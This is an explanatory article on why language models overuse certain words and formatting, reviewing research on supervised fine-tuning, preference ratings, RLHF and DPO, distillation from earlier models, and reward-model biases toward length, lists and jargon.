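# Why language models keep the writing habits of earlier models, and the part played by human preference ratings

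## What a model's writing style is and which training steps can change it

Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that generate text by predicting one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, readers have noticed habits in the models' prose. The models use em dashes, words such as "delve", "intricate" and "tapestry", and sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" much more often than people do. Some habits fade from one model version to the next, while others persist or grow.

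An *idiom* of a model is a word, punctuation mark or sentence pattern that the model uses far more often than comparable human writers do. A model's idioms and formatting habits (headers, bullet points, bold type) make up its *model style*, the way it writes without instructions about style. To explain a model style, one has to find which part of training produced each idiom. This requires a way to count idioms and some knowledge of how developers train a model before releasing it.

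### How to count an idiom

The usual unit for a word's frequency is occurrences per million words, which is the word's count in a body of text divided by the text's length in words, times a million. The factor of overuse is the model's rate divided by the rate in matched human text, meaning human text of the same kind on the same subjects.

In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) took 10,000 abstracts of papers published in 2020 from PubMed, a public database of biomedical research. They had ChatGPT-3.5 summarize each one, then had OpenAI models write new abstracts from the summaries. "Underscores" appeared 1,048.94 times per million words in the abstracts by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, compared with 4.50 times per million in PubMed abstracts from 2020.

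1,048.94 ÷ 4.50 ≈ 233

The model used the word about 233 times as often as the scientists did, or 214 times as often if the human rate is averaged over all years of PubMed (4.91 per million). The older ChatGPT-3.5 used the word only 60.39 times per million, but it used "delves" 183.17 times per million, compared with 23.01 for GPT-4o-mini.

Large differences between a model's word rates and people's deserve some suspicion, because a single faulty output can cause them. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Brown and colleagues (2024) took 12,000 human texts, from fiction to podcast transcripts, gave six models roughly the first 500 words of each, and compared each model's continuation with the author's. OpenAI's GPT-4o used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate. It also used present participial clauses ("Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring") about five times as often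 as people did, so the method works for grammar as well as for words. But the same tables show one of Meta's Llama models using "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because one output repeated the name 308 times. That repetition was a malfunction, whereas a writing habit should appear across many texts.

Whether a model seems to overuse a word depends as much on the human text chosen for comparison as on the arithmetic. ChatGPT-3.5 used "boasts" 5.37 times per million words in Juzek and Ward's abstracts. That is far more than the 0.16 in PubMed, but less than half the 14.11 in a collection of mostly news text. The Economist, in a study that Gruber (2026) quotes, compared four companies' models with its own articles. This matches topic and format closely, but it counts any departure from one magazine's house style as a mark of AI.

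How closely a model appears to match human writing can depend heavily on which human writing it is compared with. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had an open model, OLMo 32B, continue human stories from three sources. In the New Yorker stories, about 41 percent of the human authors' sentences expressed conflict, surprise or curiosity, roughly 21 percentage points more than in the finished model's continuations. The gap was only about 7 points for stories from a guided writing workshop and 6 for stories from a free self-publishing site, so a test on the self-published stories alone would have made the model seem close to the human writers.

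### Frequency and quality

The verb "underscores" is fine in any single abstract, and its frequency becomes odd only across thousands of them. Readers have to judge separately whether a given text is bad.

Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, asked 19 experts in fields such as writing, linguistics and philosophy to define "slop", the popular word for low-quality text that seems to come from AI. Nine mentioned irrelevance, seven mentioned factual errors and seven mentioned repetition. Tone came up three times and needlessly complex vocabulary once. Removing every overused word would therefore leave most of these problems in place.

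Three professional copy-editors then marked faulty passages in news articles and short answers to questions. They largely marked the same passages, with 64 to 80 percent of the highlighted passages overlapping between any two editors. They barely agreed on whether a whole text was slop. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.11. Kappa tends to look low when one label is uncommon, and the editors called only 36 percent of articles slop, but a measure that corrects for this still reached no more than 0.21. Some of the articles were by human journalists, and human writing can also read as slop.

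An idiom count therefore cannot replace a judgment of quality. One person's overall judgment is noisy, which matters because a large part of training depends on such judgments.

### The training steps, in order

Developers first train the model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of web pages, books and other documents. They adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The result is a *base model*, which does little except continue text and may follow a question with more questions. At this stage the model learns from the writing of everyone whose text is in the collection, and the only people whose taste affects its style are the engineers who select and filter the documents.

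Everything after that is *post-training*. It normally starts with *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT), in which developers train the model to imitate example answers to example requests. The model still learns to predict the next token, but the text it predicts is now the answer, so it picks up the examples' layout and stock phrases as it learns to answer. The examples may come from hired writers or from an earlier model. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) cites work in which a thousand or fewer examples were enough to make a base model follow instructions. A small group of writers, or a single earlier model, could therefore set the style of everything the new model writes.

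Developers then collect *preference ratings*. A rater sees two or more answers to the same request and picks the better one. A model usually writes the answers, so the rater contributes taste rather than wording. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes this as low-paid, repetitive work that companies often outsource to the Global South. Developers have published little about who the raters are. Juzek and Ward suspect that hurried raters use certain words as a quick stand-in for quality, since a word is faster to check than an argument. Their follow-up paper, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), found that hired raters slightly preferred such words.

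Often the rater is an *AI judge*, a language model that rates answers in place of a person. Its preferences come from its own training and may differ from an editor's. Shaib and colleagues gave three models the same guide to slop that the copy-editors had used, and the models' yes-or-no labels agreed with the human labels no better than chance.

Raters can only judge a tiny fraction of the answers a model might give. To extend their judgments, developers train a *reward model*, which reads a request and an answer and returns a score, r. The standard recipe assumes that the gap between two scores fixes the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B:

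P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The ratings don't include reasons, so if the preferred answers happen to use some word slightly more often, the score can come to depend on that word.

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), the model in training generates answers, known as *rollouts*, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more probable. Left alone, this would drive the model toward any strange text that the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a *reference model*, usually the model as it stood after SFT. Training maximizes the average over rollouts of

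r(answer) − β × log(p(answer) / p_ref(answer))

where p is the probability the current model gives to the answer, p_ref is the reference model's probability, and β sets the strength of the penalty. This has a consequence for style. The rollouts are the model's own prose, so no new writer enters, and an idiom that SFT has already put into the reference model costs nothing to keep. Unless the reward model marks it down, there is no pressure to lose it.

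*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) uses the same ratings without a separate reward model. It replaces the score r in the formula for the rater's choice with β × log(p(answer) / p_ref(answer)) and fits the language model directly to the recorded preferences. This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Another model may have written both answers, so the language model can pick up new ways of writing from them as well as the raters' taste.

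Many developers now add reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks, for instance, whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. The reward is designed not to depend on anyone's taste.

### Base models and finished models

In English, base models often write more like people than post-trained models do, as we would expect if a model's style comes from post-training. Reinhart and colleagues found that Llama 3 base models used most grammatical features at close to human rates, while the rates for the post-trained versions were much further from human ones.

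*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) tested the point on a wider set of models. The researchers split texts from a corpus of contemporary British English in two, had each model continue the first 500 words, and compared the continuation with the author's real second part. They used six dimensions of style that the linguist Douglas Biber worked out in 1988 from features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from conversational to informational prose, for example, and another from narrative to non-narrative. Human authors' style also shifts between the two parts of a text, so the researchers divided each model's average shift on each dimension by the standard error of the human shift, then combined the six results into one distance.

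The base version of Llama 3.1 came closest to the human texts, with a shift about as large as the drift within the human texts. OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model in the test, also did well, especially at matching how explicitly the human texts refer to things, which most other models failed to do.

The advantage of base models was found in English and could not be tested in Czech, because no true base model produced usable Czech. Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's old base model both failed, and most base models repeated fragments or slipped back into English. The only remaining candidate was GPT-3.5 Turbo in a mode that simply continues text, but OpenAI had already put that model through RLHF. Its overall distance from human Czech was about the same as that of its chat version. Claude 3 Opus, a post-trained model, had the best Czech result, but its distance was nearly as large as that of the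 worst models in English.

Even in English, the base model in Li and colleagues' study looks close to human on average partly because its differences from human writing go in many directions and offset one another. Its style varied about six times as much from story to story as the human authors' did, and 47 percent of its sentences expressed conflict, compared with 20 percent of theirs. After post-training, the variation fell to about half the human level, and the model settled on a single style that was further from the human authors' than the base model's had been. *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a much smaller model, OLMo-1B. The base version already diverged from human text on 18 of 24 features, and the post-trained version diverged on 22, with far larger excesses.

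Comparing a base model with a finished one can't show which post-training step changed the writing style, because several steps lie between them. In their 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward found that "nuanced" appeared 0.6 times per million words in text from a Llama 3.2 base model and 51.4 times per million in text from the post-trained version. They thought preference training was the most plausible cause because no one had linked the other steps to word overuse.

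Some developers of open models release the intermediate versions, so researchers can compare style after each training step. These comparisons show that more than one step changes it. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied two such families, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, and found that many habits peculiar to one model became pronounced at SFT. Later steps made the two families differ more in their use of headers and stock openings, and less in how densely they used lists. These results compare models with each other and don't directly measure distance from human style. In Li and colleagues' data, that distance rose from 0.25 in the base model to 0.41 after SFT and 0.53 after DPO, then hardly changed under RLVR.

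Model size also seems to affect which training step narrows a model's writing more. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) tracked how many continuations remain plausible as a model writes a story. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, SFT reduced that number most, by 42.3 percent, compared with 20.5 percent for DPO. In the 13-billion-parameter version, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6 percent compared with 14.9 percent for SFT. These results suggest that neither step is solely responsible for the narrowing.

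Fortier and colleagues disagree with this whole approach, arguing that sameness is already latent in the base model and that SFT only brings it out. In one experiment, they fine-tuned a Llama base model on about a thousand examples, one of which compared time to a sandwich. When they asked for a metaphor about time using that example's prompt, the model still compared time to a river in 48 of 100 tries. It adopted the sandwich metaphor only when the training data included five to seven copies of it. This is good evidence for their argument about ideas, but it is less clear whether it applies to idioms. In the same experiments, a model readily adopted a sentence format from 30 examples, and a format is much more like an idiom than a metaphor's image is.

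### Three routes from an earlier model to a later one

Milička and colleagues give another reason why davinci-002 did well. It was the last model in their set that OpenAI had not trained on text from earlier language models. They could not rule out such training for newer base models such as Llama. A base model today may have been trained on a great deal of machine-written text before post-training starts.

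Training one model, the *student*, on the outputs of another, the *teacher*, is called *distillation*. Developers do it to pass on abilities cheaply, but the text that contains the teacher's knowledge also contains its phrasing. Old phrasing therefore reaches a new model most directly through the training examples its developers choose. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, an open model with unusually good documentation, used about 2.2 million examples from sources that include GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The oldest of these three, GPT-3.5, is the model family behind the original ChatGPT.

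Preference pairs can also pass on an earlier model's writing habits. Models usually write the answers that raters compare, and a rater cannot reward a phrasing that neither answer contains. If all the answers share an idiom, the preferred one will have it too. When the judge is also an AI, older models can both write the answers and choose between them. Olmo 3 Instruct's roughly 260,000 preference pairs include some that GPT models judged.

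Web pages written with AI also end up in the collections that developers use to train base models, so a new model can learn from earlier ones without a developer choosing a teacher. Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (2026) used a detection program to check almost half a million English pages. In July 2026, the program flagged 10 percent of a sample of 10,000 pages, and more than a third of the pages published since ChatGPT's release. The program makes mistakes, since it also flagged about 1 percent of .com pages collected in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, but that share is small compared with the later rise. Em dashes became about twice as frequent on the sampled pages between 2023 and 2026.

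Some of that increase may come from people's own writing. The Reuters Institute reports research in which words that ChatGPT overuses also became more common in conversational podcasts, which are probably unscripted. A later model could then learn an earlier model's phrasing from human writers who had picked it up. However, Pew's figures describe the web, not the training data, and the largest developers do not publish how much of this text they filter out before training.

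## Do human raters prefer the words that models overuse?

Comparing a base model with a finished one can show that post-training made a word more common, but not that anybody liked the word. If preference ratings are the cause, people who do the raters' job should tend to prefer texts that contain the overused words. Juzek and Ward tested this in their 2025 follow-up. They identified the words that post-training had made more common in one of Meta's Llama models, then paid people to choose between texts with many of those words and texts with few. The participants showed a small preference for the texts with many, choosing them 52.4 percent of the time.

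### The words that post-training raised in Llama

Juzek and Ward used Llama 3.2 3B, a small model that Meta released in a base version and a post-trained version called Instruct. They took 10,000 PubMed abstracts from 2020 and dropped the very short ones, leaving 9,853. They gave each version the first half of every abstract to continue. After GPT-4o removed loops and chatty remarks, the base version's continuations came to 2.3 million words and Instruct's to 2.2 million. A program then grouped the forms of each word, so that "underscores" and "underscored" counted as the same verb.

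"Nuanced" rose most, by a reported 8,343 percent. "Underscore" went from 4.3 to 124.9 occurrences per million words, about 29 times as often, and "firstly" from 2.4 to 119.2. The very largest increases are imprecise. The base model's rate for "nuanced" was 0.6 per million, or one or two occurrences in a text of this size, so a few more would have made the reported increase much smaller. Instruct used the word more than a hundred times, so the rise itself is clear. "Radar" also made the list, but only because several of the source abstracts were about radar and Instruct stayed on the subject while the base model did not.

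A model can use a word more often after post-training without overusing it, if the base model used it too rarely. Juzek and Ward therefore also compared Instruct's text with the second halves that the scientists wrote. Of the 814 words that Instruct used significantly more than the base model did, it also used 813 significantly more than the scientists did. The researchers also collected 32 words that earlier studies had identified as overused by language models, and 28 of them were on the Llama list. Most of those studies examined ChatGPT's effects on scientific writing, so two companies' models seem to overuse many of the same words.

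### The rating experiment

Juzek and Ward tried to measure raters' preferences in an earlier study with 201 people in India. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote two abstracts for each paper, one with at least three of the overused words and one with none. Overall, raters slightly preferred the version without the words, but the difference was not statistically significant. Half of the pairs had a version with "delve" in its first sentence, and in those pairs raters chose the other version about 58 percent of the time. They showed no clear preference in the remaining pairs. Juzek and Ward partly blamed their own design, because making a model use a word like "surpasses" where it doesn't fit produces a worse abstract.

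For the new experiment, Juzek and Ward let the overused words occur naturally in generated text. GPT-4o reduced 50 abstracts to keywords, and Llama Instruct wrote 500 new abstracts from each set of keywords. Juzek and Ward kept only versions of 90 to 110 words that contained none of the 21 most notorious words, such as "delve", "realm" and "underscore". This left 8,710 of the 25,000. The experiment therefore tests less famous overused words, and its result does not apply directly to the words that started the discussion.

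Juzek and Ward then scored each abstract by adding up its words' percentage increases from the base model to Instruct, each divided by 1,000. "Revolutionize" (up 1,160 percent) added 1.16, while "of" (up 2 percent) added almost nothing. Within each set of keywords, they paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest-scoring one. They kept the 30 pairs with the widest score gaps among those whose lengths matched. The high-scoring versions had an average score of 7.2 and an average length of 105 words, and the low-scoring versions averaged 1.7 and 104 words.

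The 400 recruits were from Global South countries where English is an official or common language, 90 percent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia. Juzek and Ward chose them to resemble the people who rate answers for AI companies. Ward acknowledged in a radio interview, Science Friday's *‘Delving’ Into The ‘Realm’ Of AI Word Choice* (2025), that this resemblance is a guess. Each recruit saw 20 of the pairs and a few items that checked attention and language skills. The researchers excluded 187 people, or 46.8 percent, mostly because they missed an instruction to click the left button, which was placed in the middle of a text. They describe this as a normal rate for online studies. The remaining 213 people supplied 4,039 ratings.

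These raters chose the version with more of the overused words 52.4 percent of the time. If they had chosen by coin flip, a difference this large would arise less than once in a hundred experiments (chi-square test).

However, the chi-square test assumes that every rating is independent, although each person gave about 19 of them. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, but they tested its average against zero instead of the 50 percent expected by chance. Their figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, which puts the preference only about 1.5 standard errors above 50 percent. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in roughly one experiment out of eight. The preference may well be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the chi-square result suggests.

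Raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6 percent of the time when it contained "nuanced", compared with 54.5 percent in the other pairs. The averages imply that about eight of the 30 pairs contained the word. Juzek and Ward noticed this difference only afterwards. They suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out to raters, as "delve" seems to have done in India, and say that more data is needed.

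This reversal fits poorly with the main result. A single "nuanced" adds 8.3 to a text's score, more than the average high version's total score, so these pairs had the widest score gaps in the set. If raters were choosing texts because they liked overused words, their preference should have been strongest in these pairs.

The paired texts also differed in more than the listed words. Llama wrote them as separate abstracts from the same keywords, so sentence structure or level of detail could vary along with the vocabulary. Juzek and Ward read the pairs and saw no such pattern, but they don't rule it out. Swapping single words in otherwise identical texts would have isolated the effect of the words better, but it might have produced the forced phrasing that spoiled the earlier study.

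### How a slight preference can grow

If the 52.4 percent figure is right, such a small preference could still help explain why a word becomes 29 times as common. Preference training favors the answers with the best balance of reward and penalty rather than copying the raters' percentages into the model, and the standard method can greatly magnify a small preference.

RLHF maximizes the average of r − β × log(p / p_ref) over the model's answers. Since r is the same as β × log(exp(r/β)), the two terms combine into

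−β × log( p / (p_ref × exp(r/β)) )

The average of this expression is highest when p is proportional to the product it is divided by. The ideal result of training is therefore

p(answer) ∝ p_ref(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

As before, p and p_ref are the probabilities that the tuned model and the reference model give to an answer, r is the answer's score, and β is the strength of the penalty. "Exp" is the exponential function, and ∝ means "proportional to". Dividing the right-hand side by its sum over all possible answers gives the actual probabilities. DPO is meant to produce the same result.

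When we compare two answers, A and B, that sum cancels out:

p(A) / p(B) = p_ref(A) / p_ref(B) × exp( (r(A) − r(B)) / β )

The raters' choices give the gap in reward. Under the usual assumption about how scores relate to choices, a 52.4 percent preference corresponds to

r(A) − r(B) = log(0.524 / 0.476) ≈ 0.096

Training then multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.096/β). If the reference model was equally likely to write either text, the results for three values of β are:

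| β | Odds of the preferred text multiply by | Its share, starting from 50 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 2.6 | 72 percent |
| 0.05 | about 6.8 | 87 percent |
| 0.02 | about 120 | 99 percent |

The raters' odds were 1.10 to 1, and training raises those odds to the power 1/β. At β = 0.1 they become 1.10^10, or about 2.6 to 1, and at β = 0.02 they become 1.10^50, or about 117 to 1. If the penalty is weak enough, training turns almost any consistent preference into a near-certainty.

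This illustration applies to whole texts and does not predict how often a model will use any single word. It also starts from an extreme contrast, because each pair compared the most and least loaded of about 174 versions on average. Two ordinary answers would differ less, and the reward gap between them would normally be smaller. Real training also stops short of the ideal result and relies on a reward model that may exaggerate the raters' preferences. But a developer who starts another round of training from the tuned model can multiply the odds again.

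The exponent also magnifies the uncertainty. With a standard error of 1.6 points, the true preference could plausibly be from about 49 to 55.5 percent. At β = 0.1, the odds could therefore change by anything from a fall of a quarter to a ninefold rise.

"Nuanced" is again hard to explain. At β = 0.1, a preference of 46.6 percent would cut the odds of a text containing it to about a quarter of what they were, yet it was the word that rose most in Llama. Perhaps Meta's raters worked before "nuanced" became suspect, or never shared the recruits' dislike of it. Otherwise, some other part of post-training must have raised its use enough to outweigh the ratings.

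### Dialect, age and hurried reading

If raters do prefer these words, the best-known explanation is their dialect. According to this explanation, "delve" is ordinary in Nigerian English, and raters passed it on to the models. In April 2024 the essayist and investor Paul Graham posted that he had received an email proposing a project and took the word "delve" in it as a sign that ChatGPT had written it. Nigerians criticized the post, as the news site TheCable reported. That same month Alex Hern of the Guardian linked the word to cheap outsourced labor in Africa.

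In their earlier study, Juzek and Ward looked for their 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, a set of text collections from different English-speaking countries. They found no variety of English in which the words were especially common. This is only weak evidence against the dialect explanation, because most of the collections hold about a million words and a rare word like "delve" may appear only a few times in each.

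Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, tested the idea on actual models by comparing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1. Scale AI, a company that supplies raters to AI developers, closed its platform Remotasks to Nigerian workers in March 2024. Meta released Llama 2 about eight months before the closure and Llama 3.1 about four months after it, so Nigerian raters could have influenced Llama 2 but probably not Llama 3.1. The comparison assumes that Meta used Scale AI's workers. Chooi considers this highly likely, but infers it from the firm's wide use in the industry and Meta's later purchase of 49 percent of it.

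Chooi counted pairs of neighboring words in the models' answers and measured how much their patterns differed from those in collections of Nigerian and American English, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). The base versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 were equally close to Nigerian English relative to American English. Chooi reports that after post-training, Llama 2 had moved toward Nigerian English and Llama 3.1 away from it.

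This movement is relative. Post-training took Llama 2 further from both kinds of English, from 0.6913 to 0.6946 for Nigerian and from 0.7062 to 0.7128 for American, but the move away from the Nigerian texts was smaller by about 0.003. Llama 3.1 also moved further from both, and slightly more from the Nigerian texts. The effect could have other causes, because the two text collections also differ in subject matter and Meta changed other parts of its post-training between the two models. A more suggestive finding is that the post-trained Llama 2 avoided contractions such as "it's", while Llama 3.1 used more of them. Chooi connects this with the formal English that Nigerian schools teach.

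Chooi found only five word pairs containing "delve" itself among 400,782 in the Nigerian collection and 22 among 7 million in the American one, so the Nigerian rate was about four times as high, which fits the popular story. But post-training raised the count from one to seven in Llama 2 and from two to twelve in Llama 3.1, so the word also rose steeply in the model that Nigerian raters had probably not worked on. Chooi doesn't think such small counts can settle the question. Raters may have made Llama 2 more formal, but the evidence so far doesn't show that they caused the rise in "delve".

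Evidence from other languages also limits how much an English dialect could explain. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) lists words for care or rigor, emphasizing, and importance among those overused in several languages. A model might carry habits over from English, but Nigerian English seems unlikely to directly cause the overuse of particular Chinese or German words.

Raters' age is another possible explanation. According to Juzek and Ward, people who do rating work tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT appeared. The models may then have sped up a normal generational change in vocabulary. In the Science Friday interview, Juzek contrasted the sudden jump of "delve" with ordinary vogue words, which take several years to spread. Preference training could turn a slow trend into a sudden jump because everyone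 who uses the finished model gets the new vocabulary at once.

The weak point is the link between the trend and the raters. A word's rise in scientific abstracts shows what scientists were writing, and a 25-year-old rater in Nairobi or Manila may not share their taste. The recruits in the 2025 experiment were 30 years old on average, and Juzek and Ward leave to future research whether younger raters favor the words more than older ones do.

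The remaining explanation is that hurried raters treat certain words as a sign of quality. If so, working conditions matter more than a rater's home country or age. Juzek and Ward mention research in which evaluators put style ahead of content, which makes the idea plausible, but their own experiment was poorly suited to testing it. They paid an average of $15 an hour, warned people who went too fast, and removed those who failed the attention checks or answered too many items implausibly fast. The 213 people left were the more careful readers. The excluded half might have had a much stronger preference for overused words, or might have clicked at random and shown no preference.

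Unlike the other two explanations, hurried reading can account for the reversals. Raters in a hurry can treat a word as a sign of good writing, then as a sign of machine writing once enough people have heard that models overuse it. This may have happened to "delve" and perhaps "nuanced". Raters' dialect and age don't change so quickly. If raters learn to distrust the famous words, later training should make those words rarer without affecting the less famous ones. The fall in "delves" and the rise in "underscores" between ChatGPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini would fit this explanation. Juzek and Ward list a reaction by raters as one possible reason for that change, alongside deliberate intervention by OpenAI and side effects of their own method.

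### Preference training or supervised fine-tuning?

Dialect, age and haste matter only if preference ratings increased the use of these words. The Llama comparison can't establish this, because it spans the whole of post-training. The same problem affects an earlier test in which Juzek and Ward measured how improbable the words in different texts were according to Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts scored as slightly more improbable than human ones under the base version (1.633 against 1.616 per word), but clearly less improbable under the chat version (0.886 against 1.051). Some part of post-training had made ChatGPT's prose more predictable to the model than human prose, but the test could not identify which part, or whether the overused words were the reason.

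In the same test, ChatGPT's abstracts were already slightly more predictable than human ones to the base version of Llama 3.1 (1.838 against 1.854, where lower means more predictable). The difference is small and could be due to chance, but it is what one would expect if Meta's newer training data contained more text by ChatGPT, which would be one way for habits to pass between models.

Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, extended the comparison from Llama to six model families, with 42,000 abstracts from 2012 to 2021. They recorded whether a word appeared at all in a 50-word stretch of each text, so a single output that repeats a name hundreds of times can no longer distort the result. They also devised a measure of how much overuse appears only after the base stage:

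shift = min(I − H, I − B) − max(0, B − H)

H, B and I are the shares of stretches of text that contain the word in human writing, the base model's output and the post-trained model's output, respectively. If these shares are 10, 12 and 20 percent, the shift is min(20 − 10, 20 − 12) − (12 − 10), or 6 percentage points. The measure subtracts any overuse that the base model already had.

Base models already overused several words. On average, they exceeded the human share for "suggest" by 9.6 points and post-trained models did so by 9.3, so raters can't have caused that overuse. But 7.5 of the 7.7 points of overuse for "furthermore" appeared after the base stage, and "highlight" and "crucial" show the same pattern. Over all words, post-trained models were closer to human usage than their base versions in five of the six families. When the researchers counted only nouns, verbs, adjectives and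 adverbs, the order reversed in four families. In a check on 8,400 further abstracts, Llama, the only family in the 2025 study, was also the only one that post-training had moved away from human usage overall.

Juzek and colleagues call their measure the Triangulated Preference Shift, but it cannot separate the effect of preference ratings from that of instruction tuning, a form of supervised fine-tuning that the post-trained models had also gone through. It also gives most weight to common words, so it provides little information about rare ones such as "delve". The study does show that words like "furthermore" become more common after the base stage in other models as well as Llama.

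To separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference training, *Not X, but When* (Peng, Jing and colleagues, 2026) compares versions of models from different stages of training. It tracks a Mandarin sentence pattern, *bushi X, ershi Y* ("not X, but Y"). In all five open model families studied, the pattern was more frequent after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model. In the two families with a DPO version, Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, it became more frequent still after DPO. In these two families' public training data, the answers that raters or AI judges preferred were also more likely to contain the pattern than the answers they rejected, by 14.7 percent for Tülu 3 and 26.5 percent for OLMo 2.

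Both steps therefore seem to increase use of the pattern, at least for this idiom. But most of these open models used it less than the human writers did, while five commercial models used it 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as the human writers. The small increases in the open models may not explain the heavy overuse in the commercial ones.

None of this work shows that preference ratings cause a change in a model. Juzek and Ward did not train a model on the choices they collected, and Peng and colleagues only observed models that others had trained. Peng and colleagues describe the missing experiment. Researchers would start from one fine-tuned model, edit the preference pairs so that the two answers in each pair differ only in the pattern, and keep everything else fixed. They would repeat the training several times to see whether the model's use of the pattern changes with the edits.

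## How reward models and preference pairs exaggerate a liking for style

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) reports something close to Peng and colleagues' missing experiment, using lists and bold type, which a program can count easily. The experiment started with about 71,600 preference pairs in which neither answer had such formatting. A reward model trained on these pairs gave the higher score to an answer with a list 51 percent of the time, close to chance. Adding about a hundred pairs in which only the preferred answer had a list, or 0.14 percent of the data, raised that figure to 71.5 percent. When such pairs made up 0.7 percent of the data, the figure reached 77.5 percent.

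A small number of preference pairs can make a reward model favor lists because the signs of a correct answer vary between questions, while lists look much the same everywhere. If lists win more often than they lose, raising the score of every answer that contains one improves the model's fit to the ratings. The training procedure does not distinguish this shortcut from learning what makes an answer good.

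The figure for bold type also rose, from 57.5 to 88 percent, with 0.7 percent of added data. The starting figure is odd because the original pairs contained no bold type. One possible reason is that a reward model inherits some preferences from the language model it is built from. The researchers built this one from a Llama chat model that used bold type in more than half of its answers on a standard test.

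They then used a reward model with both biases to train a language model by DPO in several rounds, replacing the reference model after each round. After one round, on a third of the data, the language model used the formatting about as much as a model trained on all the data at once. Further rounds made it use the formatting much more than that, as one would expect if each round multiplies the odds of formatting again.

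### Testing one feature at a time

Ordinary preference data contain similar imbalances that nobody planted. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a public collection used to train many open reward models. When only one of the two answers used list formatting, it was the preferred answer 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for technical jargon was 54.4 percent.

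If lists were the only difference a reward model could detect between the answers, it would best fit the 65.5 percent preference for lists with a score gap of log(0.655 / 0.345), or about 0.64. With β at 0.1, ideal preference training would then multiply the odds of a list by about 600, compared with 2.6 for the 52.4 percent preference in Juzek and Ward's experiment. But the answers with lists may also have been more complete, in which case their content would explain part of the gap. Measuring how much a list itself raises the score requires two answers that differ in little else.

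Bharadwaj and colleagues made such pairs for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness (many broad claims in place of a few specific ones). For each feature, they had GPT-4o answer 100 questions, rewrite each answer to have more of the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. In the jargon pairs, plain advice about exercise and blood pressure might become a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". The researchers compared the two rewrites with each other and left out the original because rewriting also makes small, unintended changes to a text, and only the original had not been rewritten.

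Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. The researchers then calculated two figures for each feature:

skew = share of pairs in which the model scores the version with more of the feature higher

miscalibration = share of pairs in which the model's choice differs from the human majority's

The right skew depends on what people prefer, so it is not necessarily 50 percent. If people choose the answer with more jargon 21 percent of the time, a good reward model should do so about as often. Miscalibration should be as low as possible, and choosing at random would give a miscalibration of 50 percent.

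Four reward models trained on Skywork chose the longer answer 60.1 percent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 percent of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. Miscalibration averaged 39.4 percent over the five features and exceeded 50 percent for jargon and vagueness, so the reward models agreed with people less than half the time on those two. On average, having more of a feature correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times as predictive of the models' choices as of people's, which understates the problem because the two correlations have opposite signs.

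Lists were the exception. The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5 percent of the time, but people chose it roughly as often, and miscalibration was only about 15 percent. The training data was also more imbalanced for lists than for jargon, so a large imbalance doesn't have to produce a large error. For jargon, the error was severe even though the imbalance was small. Answers with jargon may have won in the original data because they tended to be better for other reasons.

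To repair the reward models, the researchers used GPT-4o to add a given feature to the rejected answer in training pairs where neither answer had it. They kept the original preference, so the new pairs trained the reward model on cases where an answer with the feature was rejected. Training on 500 to 1,000 such pairs per feature, in some cases with a few hundred ordinary pairs, reduced average miscalibration from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average gap between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10.0 points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

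| Feature | Change in skew (points) | Change in miscalibration (points) | 95 percent interval for miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

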